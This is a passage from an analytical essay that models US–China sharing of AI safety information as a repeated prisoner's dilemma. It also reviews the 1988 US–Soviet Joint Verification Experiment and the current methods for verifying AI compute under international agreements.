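Sharing warnings is better for a government whatever the other side does, so it benefits from reciprocity but doesn't need it. Sharing test results is better only if the other side is likely enough to share too. If it shares with probability *p*, sharing yields 3*p* on average and holding back yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so sharing is better when *p* is above one half. A joint announcement and a common start date may be all the two governments need. Holding back the lists always yields more in a single exchange, even after a joint announcement.

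The same information can also change rows. A government that expects its rival to exploit every admission of a fault may see even sharing a warning as a prisoner's dilemma. Much of an incident channel's design, such as leaving technical details out of the notices, is meant to keep warnings in the top row.

### The repeated game

A prisoner's dilemma looks less hopeless if the same two sides meet again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the game against each other many times. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a larger second tournament, even though everyone who entered knew the first result. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* uses the same payoffs as the bottom row of the table, in dollars.

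In the standard notation for those payoffs, T is what a side earns by withholding while the other shares, R is what each earns when both share, P is what each earns when both withhold, and S is what a side earns by sharing while the other withholds. Axelrod (2000) defines the prisoner's dilemma by T > R > P > S, usually with the extra condition that R > (S + T)/2, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

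The repeated version adds two numbers. The first, δ, is the weight a side puts on the next round compared with this one. It is low if the side is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. The second, q, is the chance in each round that the other side detects withholding. For now, we assume that detection ends the exchange for good.

If both sides always share, each earns R in every round. Since each later round counts for δ times the one before it, the total is

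R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A side that withholds once earns T in that round. With probability q the other side finds out, and both earn P in every round from then on. With probability 1 − q nobody notices and the exchange continues as before. The total is

T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R] / (1 − δ).

Sharing holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

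R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR − δq(R − P),

and moving the terms in R to the same side gives

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

T − R is what a side saves now by withholding information. R − P is what it would lose in each later round if the exchange ends. A side that plans to withhold in every round faces the same condition as one that plans to withhold only once.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the condition reduces to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). If withholding is always detected (q = 1), δ must be at least 0.5. If it is detected only a quarter of the time (q = 0.25), δ must be at least 0.8. A government has a δ of 0.8 if it cares as much about the next exchange as about this one but sees a one-in-five chance that the next will never happen. So when detection is worse, sharing holds only if the relationship is more secure.

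### What the model leaves out

The payoffs are illustrative. Nobody has measured what a list of monitoring failures is worth to China or the United States, and the two would probably value it differently. The model also treats each government as a single player, although companies hold most of the information and may withhold it from their own government.

The model's most serious omission is misread signals. Suppose an honest side looks guilty in 5% of rounds, perhaps because a company reported late, and the other side then ends the exchange. With q = 0.25, the required δ rises from 0.8 to about 0.87, because a side that shares can still be cut off. If honest behaviour looks guilty in 12.5% of rounds, no δ below 1 is high enough. A false alarm rate that would be tolerable in other settings can therefore ruin an exchange where detection is weak.

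Cooperation in the model also depends on the players expecting the game to continue. Axelrod points out that players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, which removes their reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A government that expects its AI lead to become decisive in a few years is in a similar position, since it may think that the rival's retaliation will eventually stop mattering. It might also believe that sharing information today could make it lose that lead, which raises T − R. Better detection does little to deter a government that no longer fears retaliation.

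### Five conditions for an exchange that lasts

The two sides should make small exchanges often, but this helps only if each exchange is checked adequately. Suppose they exchange information once a year, give next year's exchange a weight of 0.6 relative to this year's, and have a 25% chance of detecting withholding. Sharing fails, because at that detection rate the weight would need to be 0.8. If they split the same material into monthly exchanges, the weight on the next exchange rises to about 0.96, and a detection chance of about 4.4% per exchange is enough. But if they spread the original amount of checking over the twelve exchanges, the chance of detection falls to about 2.4% per exchange, and sharing still fails.

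Frequent contact also works better when the same people stay in place. In the First World War, British and German soldiers in facing trenches often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. In 1915 one observer noted that artillery could easily have destroyed the wagons bringing the enemy's food, but that the enemy would then have retaliated in kind. Axelrod attributes this restraint to the same small units facing each other for long periods and being able to retaliate against whoever broke the understanding. The US–China AI dialogue is less assured of this continuity while it remains part of the trade consultations.

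The two sides also need to exchange comparable kinds of information. Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* uses "specific reciprocity" for exchanges of equivalent value between specified partners, and contrasts it with a more diffuse kind. Rivals will probably have to start with the specific kind, since they have little reason to assume that favours will even out. A trade of one incident report for another is easy to judge. If Washington gave incident reports and expected access to Chinese data centres in return, the two governments would argue about whether either had cheated. However, both sides should have the same duty to report, not a quota of reports to match, because a country that reports all three of its incidents has kept its promise as well as one that had none.

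Limits on how shared information can be used reduce what the sender loses by sharing it. If each side promises not to use what it receives in court or as grounds for sanctions, and this halves that loss, R rises from 3 to 4 while T stays at 5. With q = 0.25, the required δ drops from 0.8 to about 0.57. This assumes the sender believes the promise, even though nobody can enforce it on the other side's intelligence services.

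For reciprocal sharing to hold, breaches have to be detectable soon after they happen, and someone has to be willing to look for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and that state has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). An AI agreement that relied on similar inspections could look strict on paper and have almost no chance of detecting a breach.

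The response to a breach should be quick, moderate and reversible. Axelrod was surprised to find that players did better by responding at once than by being slow to anger. A player who waits lets the other conclude that cheating works, and may later need a response so large that it causes more trouble. Axelrod applies this to arms control, where both superpowers sometimes tested the limits of their agreements.

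A temporary suspension can be enough to deter withholding. If δ is 0.9 and q is 0.25, with the payoffs above, the suspension must last at least six rounds. A mistaken accusation would then interrupt the exchange for six rounds instead of ending it. Before suspending the exchange, a government could ask the other for an explanation, which would identify many of the cases in which a company was merely late.

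### How two rivals learned to measure each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. More than a decade later neither had ratified it, because they could not agree on how to check the size of an explosion. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the explosion's power. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves, which instruments can detect from far away.

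In 1987 the American and Soviet governments sent senior specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. They agreed to try out the disputed verification methods instead of continuing to argue about them, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Soviet scientists helped measure an explosion at the American test site in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists did the same at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each team brought its own equipment to both tests, according to the Center's *Lab-to-Lab*. The experiment allowed the governments to agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

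The two sides measured the same explosions with both sets of instruments, so each learned how far the other's readings might differ from its own for innocent reasons. In the model's terms, this raised q, making a correct accusation more likely, and it also made a false accusation less likely.

The bargaining continued after the experiment. On the day of the second test, the White House announced that CORRTEX had proved effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. The statement called CORRTEX "our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). Each government had evidently hoped the results would favour its own choice.

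Soviet participants remembered the human contact more than the instruments. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, said the two sides built trust step by step, and that this made their later collaborations possible. Those collaborations did happen, although people who took part in a successful project and helped commemorate it are likely to remember it kindly.

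Relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so the experiment should not be credited with the improvement. The scientists used the existing goodwill to develop a method of checking, and there is less goodwill between Washington and Beijing now than there was then between the two sides. The scientists also had an easier task than AI inspectors would, because they measured a single quantity at a time and place that the host had announced, whereas a developer can train a model out of sight.

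American and Chinese engineers could still try something similar on a small scale. One side could train a model of no commercial value on a modest number of chips while both sides recorded the power use and network traffic with their own devices. They would then compare their estimates of how much computing was done, and repeat the exercise in the other country. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developing verification tools together would make each side more likely to trust the result.

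### What AI verification can check now

A verifier must establish that what a developer says about its computing is true and that the developer has no computing it has not mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of evidence that governments could combine to do both. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

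The sensors, for example, are meant to help inspectors check what a developer ran on its chips. The developer declares the work. Inspectors rerun a sample on a separate computer that both sides trust, and check that the results match. They also estimate from the power use how much computing the data centre did in total. If the declared work adds up to much less, the chips were also doing something else.

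Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work if employees were loyal or frightened. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet. Their study is a working paper without formal peer review, and it covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

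*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review, rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record their operations, but these were designed for finding faults and offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the numbers.

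Some methods require less trust in the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Someone would still have to work out from this raw evidence whether the chips' activity broke a rule. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Rivals would then have to let in inspectors, who may notice more than they came to check.

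*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could treat checks on where exported chips end up as a trial for later AI agreements. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The method reveals almost nothing else about the data centre. But Beijing would have little reason to welcome a tool first used to keep chips out of China, unless the two sides also applied it to American data centres.

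### What stays hidden

Finding undeclared computing is harder than checking declared computing. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that a centre a tenth of that size has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and that 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Even a centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner hides it. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

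Research is harder still to monitor. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique could find every cluster of that size. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect, but by then it might have learned a good deal.

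Much of this work concerns agreements to limit AI development, which are far more demanding than agreements to share safety information. For sharing, the prospects depend on the promise:

| Promise | How the other side could check it | Prospects now |
|---|---|---|
| To report test results for an open-weight model honestly | Repeat the test | Good |
| To report incidents that reached the other country | Compare the notice with the victim's own logs | Fair, if the victim notices |
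| To report test results for a closed model honestly | Inspect the test or have a trusted third party repeat it | Poor without the developer's consent |
| To declare all large training runs | Satellites, power records, intelligence, inspections | Fair for big sites that nobody has hidden |
| To stop a certain kind of research | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Poor |

It therefore makes sense to start with the first two promises. Even then, a side could report honestly on what the other can see and keep quiet about the rest, such as an accident contained within its own laboratories. An agreement should not depend on reports of events the other side cannot see until there is a way to check them.

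Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after a violation. Those gaps matter as much as the missing sensors, because a government that detects a breach but has no suitable response is little better off than one that misses it.

### Does competition leave room for more than talk?

Chris McGuire doubts that the US–China relationship can support much more than the September summit produced. His reason, according to VOA, is that the United States has an advantage in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A lead of several months gives both sides reason to guard their information, because the leader could lose its advantage and the follower could overtake it. In the model, both would have a large T − R and a low δ.

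McGuire still says that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about those risks and what each country could do about them within its own system. Neither kind of dialogue requires one side to trust the other with anything valuable.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings didn't expect a breakthrough from the November talks either, but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. She and McGuire disagree more about what such an agreement might lead to than about what is possible now.

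Reciprocal sharing may hold because specialists have a concrete task or because relations between their governments are improving, and history offers some support for both explanations. The Joint Verification Experiment led to a treaty and to years of work between the laboratories. The nuclear specialists had a concrete task, but relations between their governments were also improving. Little seems to have come of the 2015 US–China cybercrime hotline, though that agreement was also modest. Two cases cannot show which factor mattered more.

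Axelrod would put less weight on trust than Avrorin does. He argues that cooperation depends on the relationship lasting, and that the soldiers in the trenches did not need to like each other. On this view, a small exchange is useful because it gives each side a record of the other's conduct and something to lose, even if the governments dislike each other. But if one government expects to win soon, the exchange cannot make it value future cooperation.

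The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether leaders expect a decisive lead. If they do, McGuire is probably right about anything that resembles a prisoner's dilemma, such as sharing lists of monitoring failures. His argument is much weaker against warnings about runaway agents, which a government has reason to send even during a race. It is also weaker against common public tests, which reveal little, and these two measures would already go beyond talk.

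Political conditions can also change faster than technology. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation, some of it between rivals. But Ansari cites an estimate that reliable meters inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If a serious AI accident persuaded Washington and Beijing to accept inspections, they could use only the tools that engineers had already built and tested.
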